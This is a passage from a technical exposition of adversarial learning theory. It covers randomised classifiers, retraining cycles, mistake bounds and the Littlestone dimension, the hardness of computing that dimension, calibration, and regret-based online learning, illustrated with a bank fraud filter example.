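Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero when both sides can randomise, so the lowest loss that a mixture of classifiers can guarantee equals the highest loss that an adversary can guarantee without seeing the classifier. They assume that the loss is bounded, non-negative and upper semicontinuous in the input. Counting errors meets these conditions for neural networks with continuous activation functions, if inputs exactly on the decision boundary count as errors. The adversary always has an optimal strategy. The learner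 can get as close to its optimum as it likes, and can reach it exactly if it has finitely many classifiers to choose from, or under further continuity and compactness conditions.

### When randomising helps

Even if the adversary can't see the draw, a mixture is not always worth using. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure the benefit with a quantity they call the matching penny gap. For a given example, it is the probability of drawing a classifier that some alteration would fool, minus the highest probability of fooling the drawn classifier with one alteration chosen in advance. They prove that

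worst-case loss of the mixture = average worst-case loss of its members − average matching penny gap.

In the example on the line, both members have a worst-case loss of 1. The gap is 1/2 for the examples at 0, which make up half the data, and zero elsewhere, so the average gap is 1/4 and the formula gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, as before. A mixture beats every single classifier in the class exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss in the class. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) derives a separate condition for cases where people alter their data in their own interest.

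Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, with two labels, for every mixture some single classifier does at least as well, though it may lie outside the original class. In the example on the line, a classifier that always predicts −1 is wrong only on the +1 examples, so its loss is 1/2 under any attack, lower than the mixture's 3/4.

This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' result, because their adversary incurs a penalty for its changes and the one here doesn't. Pydi and Jog cite that penalty to explain why they find an equilibrium without randomising and Pinot and colleagues don't. Mixtures can still help when there is no penalty, because learners in practice have to choose from limited classes of classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which no linear classifier has a worst-case loss below 1/3, but an even mixture of two achieves 1/4. With more than two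 labels, randomising can help even if the learner can use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs distributions where randomising significantly reduces the lowest achievable loss.

These results concern the average number of errors, which may be the wrong measure if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack works half the time against a mixture, and the learner draws a new classifier from it for each attempt. An attacker who needs only one success has about a 97% chance of getting it within five attempts. By contrast, a single classifier that resists the attack once will resist the same attack every time.

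### Why alternating between attack and retraining can cycle

The bank could instead keep updating the hard examples by repeatedly letting the fraudsters respond to its filter and retraining on what they send. It would then switch forever between the two filters above. If the bank starts with h1, the fraudsters send B, and retraining gives h2. The fraudsters then send A, and retraining gives h1 again. Right after retraining, the bank measures losses of 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, an average of 0.15. Once the fraudsters respond, its losses are 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.75.

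Training on an archive of all the old attacks barely helps. When more than 7/12 of the archive is A, training produces h1 and the fraudsters add more B. When less than 7/12 is A, training produces h2 and they add more A. The mix of attacks in the archive converges to the least favourable distribution, but the bank keeps switching between h1 and h2. In the long run it uses h2 in 7/12 of the rounds and h1 in the rest, for an average loss of 0.725.

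The repeated play in the proof of the minimax theorem avoids this because the learner changes its probabilities gradually, the adversary responds before the draw, and the learner uses the average of its mixtures at the end. It can't simply use its last mixture, because the two sides' strategies may cycle without converging. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) recounts an earlier result by Mertikopoulos and colleagues in which this happens even though both sides use a standard low-regret method.

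The original fraud filter can cycle too. Suppose the bank always moves its threshold to the smallest fraudulent amount in its latest data, amounts are in whole dollars, and senders will trim by up to $100. At a threshold of $600, some frauds arrive at $599, so the bank lowers its threshold to $599. The threshold keeps falling by a dollar each time, and the loss falls from 2.5% to zero by the time the threshold reaches $500. No fraud can now get through, so the senders stop trimming. The smallest fraud in the new data is $600 again, and the bank moves its threshold back to $600.

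The bank could have stopped at $500, which still fit the new data perfectly. Pinot and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that both labels can occur everywhere. The cycle also depends on senders trimming only when they gain from it. If they always trimmed by $100, the smallest fraud would still be $500 and the threshold would stay there, much like the trivial equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues describe.

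Balcan and colleagues show that alternating can fail even when the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. They study linear classifiers, which give each feature of the input a weight. Some features are weak, meaning the adversary can shift them at least as far as their average is from zero. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for one label and −0.01 for the other, and the adversary can shift it by 0.02. If its weight is positive, the adversary reverses the two averages. Retraining on the altered data then makes the weight negative, and the adversary shifts the averages in the opposite direction. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

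At the equilibrium of this game, the classifier ignores the weak features, and the adversary shifts each of them just far enough that its average is zero for both labels. Only one classifier minimises the loss on the resulting distribution, so training on it, unlike training on the bank's least favourable distribution, would give the learner the equilibrium classifier. But the learner would have to solve the game to know which distribution to train on.

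In this setting a formula gives the worst alteration of each example, so Balcan and colleagues could also minimise the worst-case loss directly. They compared the two methods on synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating produced a classifier that was right on 100% of unaltered examples and 0% of altered ones, while direct minimisation produced one that was right on 70% of both.

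After ten rounds on images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack was about 20% with the alternating method and 80% with the direct method. The two methods performed similarly when each round of retraining took a single small step. With more steps per round, the alternating method did worse, as the classifier fit each attack more thoroughly but became less robust to the next one.

Retraining can also converge, for instance when the data change only slightly in response to a change in the model. When it doesn't, the learner can search for a mixture directly. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for a finite set of classifiers, though its guarantee assumes that the learner can find near-optimal attacks, which is usually NP-hard. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues allow a continuous range of classifiers.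 Their method adjusts both the classifiers and their probabilities, and has the adversary respond to the learner's strategy averaged over time. They prove that an idealised version, with infinitely small steps, converges to an equilibrium in mixtures.

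## When counterexamples come one at a time

When the bank retrained only on its latest data, its threshold fell gradually from $600 to $500 and then jumped back. Had it kept the older data, the threshold would have stayed at $500, because the bank had already seen a fraudulent $500 transfer. An archive helps here because every amount has a fixed label and some threshold gets all of them right. The archive of old attacks was little use against the two kinds of fraud because neither filter was free of errors. When the class contains a perfect hypothesis, each error permanently rules out other hypotheses. For many classes, this limits how many errors an adversary can force, even if it sees every hypothesis before choosing the next example.

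### Equivalence queries and mistake bounds

Dana Angluin introduced learning from equivalence queries in 1988. One hypothesis c in H, the target, labels every input correctly, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, describe each round as follows:

1. The learner proposes a hypothesis h.
2. If h is the target, the environment accepts it and the game ends.
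3. Otherwise the environment can return a counterexample, which is an input x where h(x) differs from c(x), together with the correct label c(x).

In this version, the environment may also accept a hypothesis that is wrong but good enough. A worst-case adversary accepts a hypothesis only when it has to, and otherwise looks for the counterexample that gives the learner the least information.

Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model, also from 1988, follows the standard protocol for repeated play, in which the learner sees each input before predicting its label. The adversary doesn't have to fix a target in advance, but some hypothesis in H must fit all the labels it has revealed. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* defines the optimal mistake bound of H as the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed against every such adversary. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes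 occur, so, as Krishnamurthy notes, the adversary can supply easy examples for the first half of the game and save the hard ones for later.

For deterministic learners, a bound in either model gives a bound in the other. Take an online algorithm that makes at most M mistakes. At any point, its predictions for all possible next inputs form a hypothesis, which the learner proposes. Any counterexample is an input on which the algorithm would have erred, so the learner gives it to the algorithm as its next example. This can happen at most M times, so the learner needs at most M + 1 queries, including the one that succeeds.

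In the other direction, a learner that needs at most M + 1 queries can play the online game with at most M mistakes. It predicts with its current hypothesis and changes that hypothesis only after a mistake, which it treats as a counterexample.

The conversion from mistakes to queries requires an improper learner, because an algorithm's predictions for all inputs may not match any hypothesis in H.

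### The halving algorithm

Suppose the bank's possible thresholds are the whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,024. A simple learner could start its threshold at $1,024 and then set it at the smallest fraud it has seen so far. This threshold always fits every example so far, but an adversary can show the learner a fraud of $1,023, then one of $1,022, and so on down to $1, causing 1,023 mistakes.

The halving algorithm does much better. It keeps the version space V, the set of hypotheses that fit every label so far, and predicts whatever the majority of V predicts. When it makes a mistake, at least half of V was wrong, so V shrinks by at least half. V always contains at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm can make at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is 10 for the 1,024 thresholds.

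For example, the bank could start with a threshold of $512. If it lets a fraud through, the amount was at most $511, and at most 511 thresholds remain. If it blocks an honest payment, the amount was at least $512, and at most 512 remain. Even if the adversary chooses the least informative error each time, each error rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds.

### The Littlestone dimension

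The number of hypotheses can greatly overstate how many mistakes an adversary can force. The exact number comes from a tree of inputs. Here is one for the four thresholds $100, $200, $300 and $400:

```
                    $200
                  /      \
             fraud        honest
              /              \
           $100              $300
           /   \             /   \
       fraud   honest    fraud   honest
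         |       |         |       |
       h_100   h_200     h_300   h_400
```

The adversary starts by showing a $200 transfer. If it labels that transfer fraudulent, it shows a $100 transfer next, and if it labels it honest, it shows a $300 transfer. Each of the four possible pairs of labels is consistent with some threshold in the class.

A mistake tree has an input at each branching point and one branch for each of the two labels. A hypothesis class H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis in H produces all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters complete trees of every depth.

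The VC dimension is defined the same way, except that the next input can't depend on the earlier labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, but the tree above has depth 2 because its second amount depends on the label of the first. The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, since a shattered set becomes a shattered tree if every branch uses the same inputs in the same order. It is at most log₂|H|, because a shattered tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and each needs a different hypothesis.

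### Why the dimension equals the number of mistakes

Let d be the Littlestone dimension of H. For the lower bound, the adversary takes a shattered tree of depth d and shows the learner the input at the root. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary reveals the opposite label, follows that branch, and shows the input at the next node. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes, and some hypothesis in H fits all the labels. A randomised learner still makes at least d/2 mistakes on average, because the adversary can choose each branch by flipping a coin.

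Littlestone's algorithm for the upper bound is now called the Standard Optimal Algorithm. It keeps the version space V, as the halving algorithm does. When an input x arrives, the algorithm splits V into the hypotheses that label x as 0 and those that label x as 1, computes the Littlestone dimension of each part, and predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension.

Suppose V has dimension k. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) gives a short proof that the two parts can't both have dimension k. If they did, each would shatter a tree of depth k, and placing x above the two trees would make a tree of depth k + 1 that V shatters. The algorithm chooses the part with the larger dimension, so a mistake leaves it with the other part, whose dimension is at most k − 1. Once the dimension reaches 0, all the remaining hypotheses agree on every input, and the algorithm makes no more mistakes.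 Starting from dimension d, it therefore makes at most d mistakes.

The algorithm is deterministic, so the adversary gains nothing by seeing what it will predict. Mohan and Tewari show that the best achievable bound is also on the order of d if the adversary chooses a distribution each round instead of a single input.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm can beat halving because a large set of hypotheses may be easy to tell apart. Suppose 100 hypotheses label an input x as fraud, and each also flags a different one of 100 other inputs. Four more hypotheses label x as honest and behave like the four thresholds in the tree, on a separate set of inputs. All other labels are "honest". Halving follows the majority and predicts that x is fraud. If x is honest, the four thresholds remain and can lead to two more mistakes, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than two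 mistakes. It predicts that x is honest, because the four thresholds have dimension 2 and the other 100 hypotheses have only dimension 1.

### Thresholds on the real line

The 1,024 thresholds have dimension exactly 10. The adversary can force ten mistakes by splitting them into two groups of 512, each of those into two groups of 256, and so on for ten levels. It can't force more, because the halving algorithm eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds with each mistake.

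If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can keep splitting indefinitely. It tracks the interval of thresholds that still fit, shows the learner the midpoint, and declares the prediction wrong. Half the interval remains, and it still contains infinitely many thresholds. The adversary can therefore force an error in every round, even though the VC dimension is 1 and 300 random transfers were enough to get the error rate below 1%. This is because the adversary soon shows almost only amounts very close to the true threshold, which are rare in a random sample.

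Rounding makes the problem finite again. Thresholds in whole cents up to $1,000 give 100,000 hypotheses and a dimension of 16. Each doubling of the precision then adds at most one mistake for the bank.

### What a proper learner loses

Suppose exactly one of n accounts is compromised, and each hypothesis flags a single account. These hypotheses form the class of singletons on n points. Its Littlestone dimension is 1, because a positive label leaves only one hypothesis.

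A proper learner must propose one of the singletons. If it flags account 7, the adversary can answer that account 7 is honest, which rules out only that one hypothesis. Braverman and colleagues use this example to show that the adversary can force n − 1 queries before a single account remains, which means 999 wrong guesses with 1,000 accounts.

An improper learner can start with the hypothesis that flags nothing. That hypothesis is wrong only on the compromised account, so the adversary can only give that account as a counterexample, which reveals the answer. Against a fixed distribution, improper learning saved at most a logarithmic factor, but here it reduces 999 mistakes to one.

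A proper learner still has advantages. Braverman and colleagues point out that developers usually update a model by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps it in the same class. A majority vote can also give meaningless predictions. Suppose each hypothesis ranks three items, and the rankings that fit the data so far are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority's predictions don't form a ranking.

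Choosing counterexamples at random, instead of adversarially, also solves the problem. When the learner flags the wrong account, its hypothesis and the target disagree on exactly two accounts, the one it flagged and the compromised one. A random choice between them reveals the compromised account half the time, so the learner needs at most three queries on average, however many accounts there are.

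### Symmetric counterexamples

Braverman and colleagues extend this result to all finite classes and to a wider range of environments. They call a counterexample generator symmetric if, given the earlier rounds, swapping the learner's hypothesis with the target would not change the probability of any counterexample. The generator that forced 999 wrong guesses isn't symmetric. It always returns the account that the learner flagged, so swapping the hypothesis with the target would make it return the compromised account instead.

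An adversary that draws inputs from a fixed distribution until one exposes an error is symmetric. So is one that goes through a fixed list and returns the first input on which the hypothesis and target disagree, which could represent users who report the simplest error they find. Fraudulent senders are not symmetric, because they reveal only frauds that the filter lets through, never honest payments that it blocks. For singletons, this asymmetry helps the bank, because a successful fraud reveals the compromised account.

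For a finite class of Littlestone dimension d, Braverman and colleagues prove that a proper learner needs at most 2d + 1 queries on average against any symmetric generator. Their proof uses the minimax theorem. Let V be the version space and k its dimension, and let P(h, c) be the probability that the counterexample leaves the dimension at k when the learner proposes h and the target is c. For any x on which h and c disagree, at most one of the two labels can leave the dimension at k, by the same tree argument as before. Since the generator is equally likely to return x if h and c swap places,

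P(h, c) + P(c, h) ≤ 1.

If the adversary draws the target from a mixture q that the learner knows, the learner can draw its hypothesis from q too. Every pair of hypothesis and target is then as likely as its reverse, so the probability of a wasted round is at most 1/2. The minimax theorem then implies that a single mixture achieves this bound against every target in V, so the learner doesn't need to know q. Each drop in dimension takes at most two queries on average, and the last query finds the target.

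The adversary can even change the target between rounds, as long as the new target fits all the earlier counterexamples and the learner draws its hypothesis after the change. But the learner has to know the probabilities with which the generator chooses counterexamples, because the mixture depends on them. This is a strong assumption for a model with real users, and Braverman and colleagues suggest studying learners that can only sample from the generator's inputs.

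For every class, any learner needs at least order d queries. In the proof, the target is at a random leaf of a shattered tree of depth d, and the generator returns the input where the paths of the hypothesis and the target separate. The paths have a one-half chance of separating at the current branching point, a one-quarter chance at the next, and so on. Each query therefore moves the learner down at most two levels on average, so reaching the bottom takes at least d/2 queries.

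### Why the class has to be finite

The 2d + 1 bound doesn't depend on the size of the class, but the class must be finite. Suppose the accounts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the environment draws counterexamples at random, giving account n a weight of 2^(−n). The dimension is still 1. If the learner flags account 3 and the compromised one is account 20, the chance that the counterexample is account 20 is about 1 in 131,000. The adversary can make the game last as long as it likes by placing the target far enough beyond the accounts the learner is likely to try.

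The minimax step fails here. For example, if the generator returns the lower-numbered of the two accounts, the learner finds the target only by naming it or a higher number, so the adversary wants a target higher than the learner's guess. Whatever mixed strategy one side uses, the other can almost always beat it by choosing a high enough number.

This does not contradict the earlier result that a finite Littlestone dimension rules out the triangular pattern behind such failures, because that result is about a game between hypotheses and examples. Here, one side chooses a guess and the other a target. An improper learner avoids the problem because it can flag nothing until it makes its one mistake.

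### When the learner doesn't see the correct label

People who use a chatbot often report that an answer is wrong without giving the right one. Braverman and colleagues model this as bandit feedback, where the learner receives the counterexample x but not its label. With two labels, the learner loses no information, because ruling out one label gives the other. With k labels, they prove that a proper learner needs at most on the order of d·k·log k queries on average, again for finite classes and symmetric generators.

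The learner doesn't know which hypotheses a counterexample rules out, so it can't shrink a single version space. It keeps a separate version space for each possible labelling of the counterexamples so far and gives each one a weight. When its hypothesis is wrong on an example x, it lowers the weight of the version spaces whose Standard Optimal Algorithm would have made the same prediction and raises the weight of the others. Each round tends either to lower the dimension of the correctly labelled version space, which can happen at most d times, or to raise its weight, which can't go on for long without the dimension falling.

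Some classes require this many queries. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers from 0 to k − 1, where k is prime. The target multiplies these by d unknown weights, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by k. Two such rules disagree on all but about 1/k of the inputs, so a random counterexample looks almost like a random input and gives the learner only about 1/k bits of information. Identifying the target takes about d·log k bits, so the learner needs about d·k·log k queries. It remains open which property of a class determines the exact number of queries under bandit feedback.

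### How hard the dimension is to compute

The Standard Optimal Algorithm computes two Littlestone dimensions for each prediction. A formula gives the dimension for thresholds, and *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives exact values for intervals and their unions. For an arbitrary class, the computation can be very slow.

*Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) reviews two versions of the problem of computing Littlestone's dimension. If a circuit describes the class, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the input is a full table of every hypothesis's label on every input, a straightforward algorithm takes n^O(log n) time for a table of size n, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

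Much of the evidence that no algorithm can do much better relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses has a solution, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) for n variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation.

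The table shows how this affects the results for the Littlestone dimension. The ones that assumed randomised ETH come from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017).

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-complete if a circuit describes the class | None | Stands |
| Hard for LOGNP, a class like NP with less guessing, if the input is a table | None | Stands |
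| Exact computation from a table can't take n^o(log n) time | ETH | Lost its support |
| Approximation within some constant factor takes nearly n^(log n) time | Randomised ETH | Lost its support |
| No polynomial-time approximation within a factor slightly below log n | ETH | Lost its support |
| No polynomial-time approximation within a factor of o(log n) | Gap-ETH | Lost this support |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any constant factor | Planted Clique | Stands, if the assumption is true |
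| No constant-factor approximation in n^o(log n) time, and no polynomial-time one within o(log n) | Strongish Planted Clique | Stands, if the assumption is true |

Randomised ETH is false because a fast deterministic algorithm also counts as a randomised one. Gap-ETH, the hypothesis that even an approximate version of 3-SAT takes exponential time, is also false, because an algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly solves that version too. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't refute the planted clique hypotheses, which are about finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. Those hypotheses still support Manurangsi's strongest conclusion, that no polynomial-time method does substantially better than always answering 1.

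The failure of ETH doesn't make the other lower bounds false, as Fortnow points out for ETH-based results in general. Some of them may also follow from a weaker hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are not that fast. The 2017 bound looks like a good candidate because its exponent already has some slack. However, Brunner and colleagues cover only polynomial-time reductions, and the 2017 bound needs larger ones, so recovering it would require a separate proof.

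A learner can avoid computing the dimension d, but the known ways of doing so lead to many more mistakes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* describes a result by Kozachinskiy and Steifer for learners that can only ask for some hypothesis that fits the data so far. Their learner makes at most on the order of 256^d mistakes, and they prove a lower bound of 3^d for learners of this kind. At d = 10, the lower bound is about 59,000 mistakes, compared with 10 for the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

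## When the adversary also sets the labels

The halving algorithm and the Standard Optimal Algorithm both assume that some hypothesis in the class fits every label. If the adversary can announce any label and the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out each prediction and announce the opposite, so the learner is wrong in every round. A fraud ring could discredit the bank's filter this way by sending a stolen payment whenever the filter would let it through, and an honest payment of its own whenever the filter would block it.

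Measuring regret instead of errors doesn't help a deterministic learner. Suppose the class has only two hypotheses, one that flags every transfer and one that flags none. Exactly one is right in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 errors in T rounds. The learner makes T errors, so its regret is at least T/2. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) credits this observation to a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover.

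The adversary doesn't need to observe a deterministic learner's predictions as they are made. They depend only on the examples, so anyone who knows the learner's algorithm can write out the whole sequence of labels in advance. An oblivious adversary can therefore harm such a learner as much as an adaptive one can.

### Putnam's argument about induction

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same trick against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly past observations support a prediction. Putnam argues in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* that "no definition of degree of confirmation can be adequate". Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the proof. For a rule that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, Putnam's two conditions amount to these:

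- If a computer could generate the sequence, the rule eventually gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, and keeps doing so.
- A computer can calculate the rule's probabilities.

No rule meets both conditions. For any rule that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, writing a 0 when the rule gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence, but the rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof in which Georg Cantor changed every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table.

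Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. If k of the first n symbols were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. It then returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is 1, and rises to 3/5, so the fourth is 0. The sequence alternates between 1 and 0 forever, yet Laplace's rule never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2.

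Putnam thought scientists could escape the argument because they propose new theories. His alternative method always uses the first proposed theory that fits the data so far. Sterkenburg replies that once someone specifies which theories get proposed and in what order, this method also becomes a definite rule and, like Carnap's method, can't meet both conditions.

Another option is to give up the second condition. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a mixture of all computable predictors, each with a starting weight. A prediction's log loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual symbol. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. By Putnam's argument, this mixture is not computable, but a mixture of finitely many computable predictors is, and it has the same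 guarantee.

The diagonal argument also requires an adversary who can compute the learner's prediction. In *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016), two programs play matching pennies forever. Each outputs a bit in every round, and the copier wins if the bits match and the evader wins if they differ. When both programs must always output a bit, the game has no equilibrium, because a player who knows the other's mixture of programs can win almost every round in the long run, with probability as close to 1 as it likes.

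The copier has the advantage if programs may run forever and running forever counts as outputting 0. After its dth loss, the copier switches to copying the dth program on a list of all programs. Unless it stops losing earlier, it reaches the evader's program after finitely many losses. The evader can't always output the opposite of the copier's answer, because it would have to output 1 whenever the copier's program runs forever, and no program can always detect that.

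### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who follows the rules of Bayesian probability must expect their own forecasts to be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that for every such forecaster, some sequence of rainy and dry days would prove this expectation wrong.

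In Oakes's example, it rains with probability x + 1/2 if the forecast x is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. It rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. Dawid's comment, printed directly after Oakes's article, gives a version without randomness, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra prove that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated, to any desired precision, whatever the weather does. Each day has three steps:

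1. The forecaster chooses a probability for each forecast they might announce.
2. The adversary decides whether it will rain.
3. The forecaster draws a forecast using the chosen probabilities and announces it.

The adversary may know the forecaster's algorithm, all the earlier forecasts and weather, and the probabilities used to draw today's forecast. But it must choose today's weather before seeing which forecast is drawn. If it could see the draw first, Dawid's construction would work again. Suppose the forecaster draws either 49% or 51%. The adversary would like rain after the first and sun after the second, but it has to choose before it knows which was drawn.

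Sergiu Hart found a short proof that uses the minimax theorem. Suppose the forecaster uses only whole percentages and the game lasts a fixed number of days, so each side has finitely many strategies. If the adversary had to commit to a plan first, even a random one, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest percent. These forecasts would be calibrated apart from rounding and luck. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of forecasting strategies does as well against every plan.

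However, a calibrated forecast can be useless. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern.

### Why regret is the measure

A classifier can use the same protection. The learner chooses a probability of flagging the transfer, the adversary fixes the label, and the learner then draws its prediction. A learner who flips a fair coin for each prediction makes T/2 errors on average instead of T. No learner can guarantee a lower average, because the adversary can choose each label by flipping a fair coin.

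Counting errors therefore can't show that any learner is better than a coin, but regret can, because it subtracts the errors of the best hypothesis in the class. With 1,000 coin-flip labels and two hypotheses, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing, the better hypothesis makes about 487 errors on average. Every learner makes 500 on average, so its expected regret is about 13, which is small compared with 1,000.

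### Multiplicative weights

One way to achieve this is the weighted majority algorithm, a multiplicative weights method that Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. In the randomised version that Ben-David and colleagues use, the learner starts by giving each of the N hypotheses a weight of 1. It flags a transfer with probability equal to the share of the total weight on hypotheses that would flag it. After seeing the label, it multiplies the weight of each wrong hypothesis by e^(−η), where η is a learning rate.

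Here is a run with thresholds of $200, $400 and $600, where each error halves a hypothesis's weight:

| Round | Transfer | Weights on $200, $400, $600 | Chance of flagging | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300, honest | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | $500, fraud | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | $300, fraud | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | $500, fraud | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
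| 5 | $300, honest | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The learner makes 2.13 errors on average and the $400 threshold makes one, so the regret is 1.13. No threshold fits all five labels, because a $300 transfer is honest in the first round and fraudulent in the third. The halving algorithm would have eliminated all three thresholds by the end of round 3.

To bound the regret, let p be the learner's chance of an error in some round. The wrong hypotheses hold a share p of the total weight, so the round multiplies the total by 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)). A standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that this is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). If L is the learner's expected number of errors over T rounds, the total weight at the end is therefore at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least e^(−ηM), where M is the number of errors that the best hypothesis makes, because that hypothesis alone has this much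 weight. Taking logarithms gives

L − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(½ T ln N). For 1,024 thresholds and 10,000 transfers, the regret is at most 186, or less than 2% of the transfers. A million hypotheses would raise the bound only to 263. This choice of η depends on T, but a learner that doesn't know T can guess a value and restart with double the guess each time the game runs longer.

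The proof doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so an adversary may base them on everything in earlier rounds, as long as it doesn't see the current draw. When the best of the N hypotheses makes only a small number of errors, M, a different η gives a better bound on the learner's expected errors, M + √(2M ln N) + ln N. If the best of the 1,024 thresholds makes 50 errors, the bound is about 83, however many transfers there are.

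### Infinite classes

The bound √(½ T ln N) is useless when N is infinite, so Ben-David and colleagues give weights to a finite set of "experts" instead of the hypotheses themselves. Let d be the Littlestone dimension of the class. If a hypothesis h in the class provided all the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most d mistakes. Someone who knew which rounds those mistakes fell in could reproduce all of h's predictions by running the algorithm and reversing its prediction in those rounds.

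The learner therefore creates one expert for every set of at most d rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm, reverses its prediction in its set of rounds, and treats the resulting predictions as the true labels. For every hypothesis in the class, some expert makes the same predictions on the actual inputs. There are at most about T^d experts, so multiplicative weights gives a regret of at most √(½ d T ln T). Running them all is usually impractical, since there are nearly 3 × 10³³ experts when d = 10 and T = 10,000.

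Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee regret below √(dT/8). Their adversary follows a path down a shattered tree of depth d. It shows the input at each node T/d times, labeling it by a fresh coin flip each time, and then follows the branch for the more frequent label. Every learner is wrong half the time on average, but some hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority label at every node on the path.

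This left a gap of a factor of √(log T) between the two bounds. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues closed it in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) by proving that the best achievable regret is on the order of √(dT).

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, the adversary can force linear regret even on a learner that randomises. With real-valued thresholds, the adversary can keep showing the midpoint of the remaining interval, as before, and flip a coin for each label. Over T rounds, the learner makes T/2 errors on average and some threshold makes none, so the expected regret is T/2.

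### What regret leaves out

Regret compares hypotheses on the examples that arrived, although the adversary might have chosen different ones for another hypothesis. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly plays something else. A learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into making every alternative look just as bad.

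The bank with the lenient and strict filters shows how much this can matter. Suppose the fraud ring stays away in the first week and afterwards attacks whenever the bank used the lenient filter the week before. If the bank always uses the lenient filter, it loses nothing in the first week and $50,000 in each of the next 51, for a total of $2.55 million. Its regret is zero, because the strict filter would have lost more every week with the same pattern of attacks. But if the bank had used the strict filter all year, the ring would never have attacked, and the bank would have lost $1.56 million.

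Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which makes the second comparison. Let f_t(x_1, ..., x_t) be the loss in round t when the learner has chosen x_1 through x_t. The policy regret against the best fixed choice is the expected value of

Σ f_t(x_1, ..., x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, ..., y).

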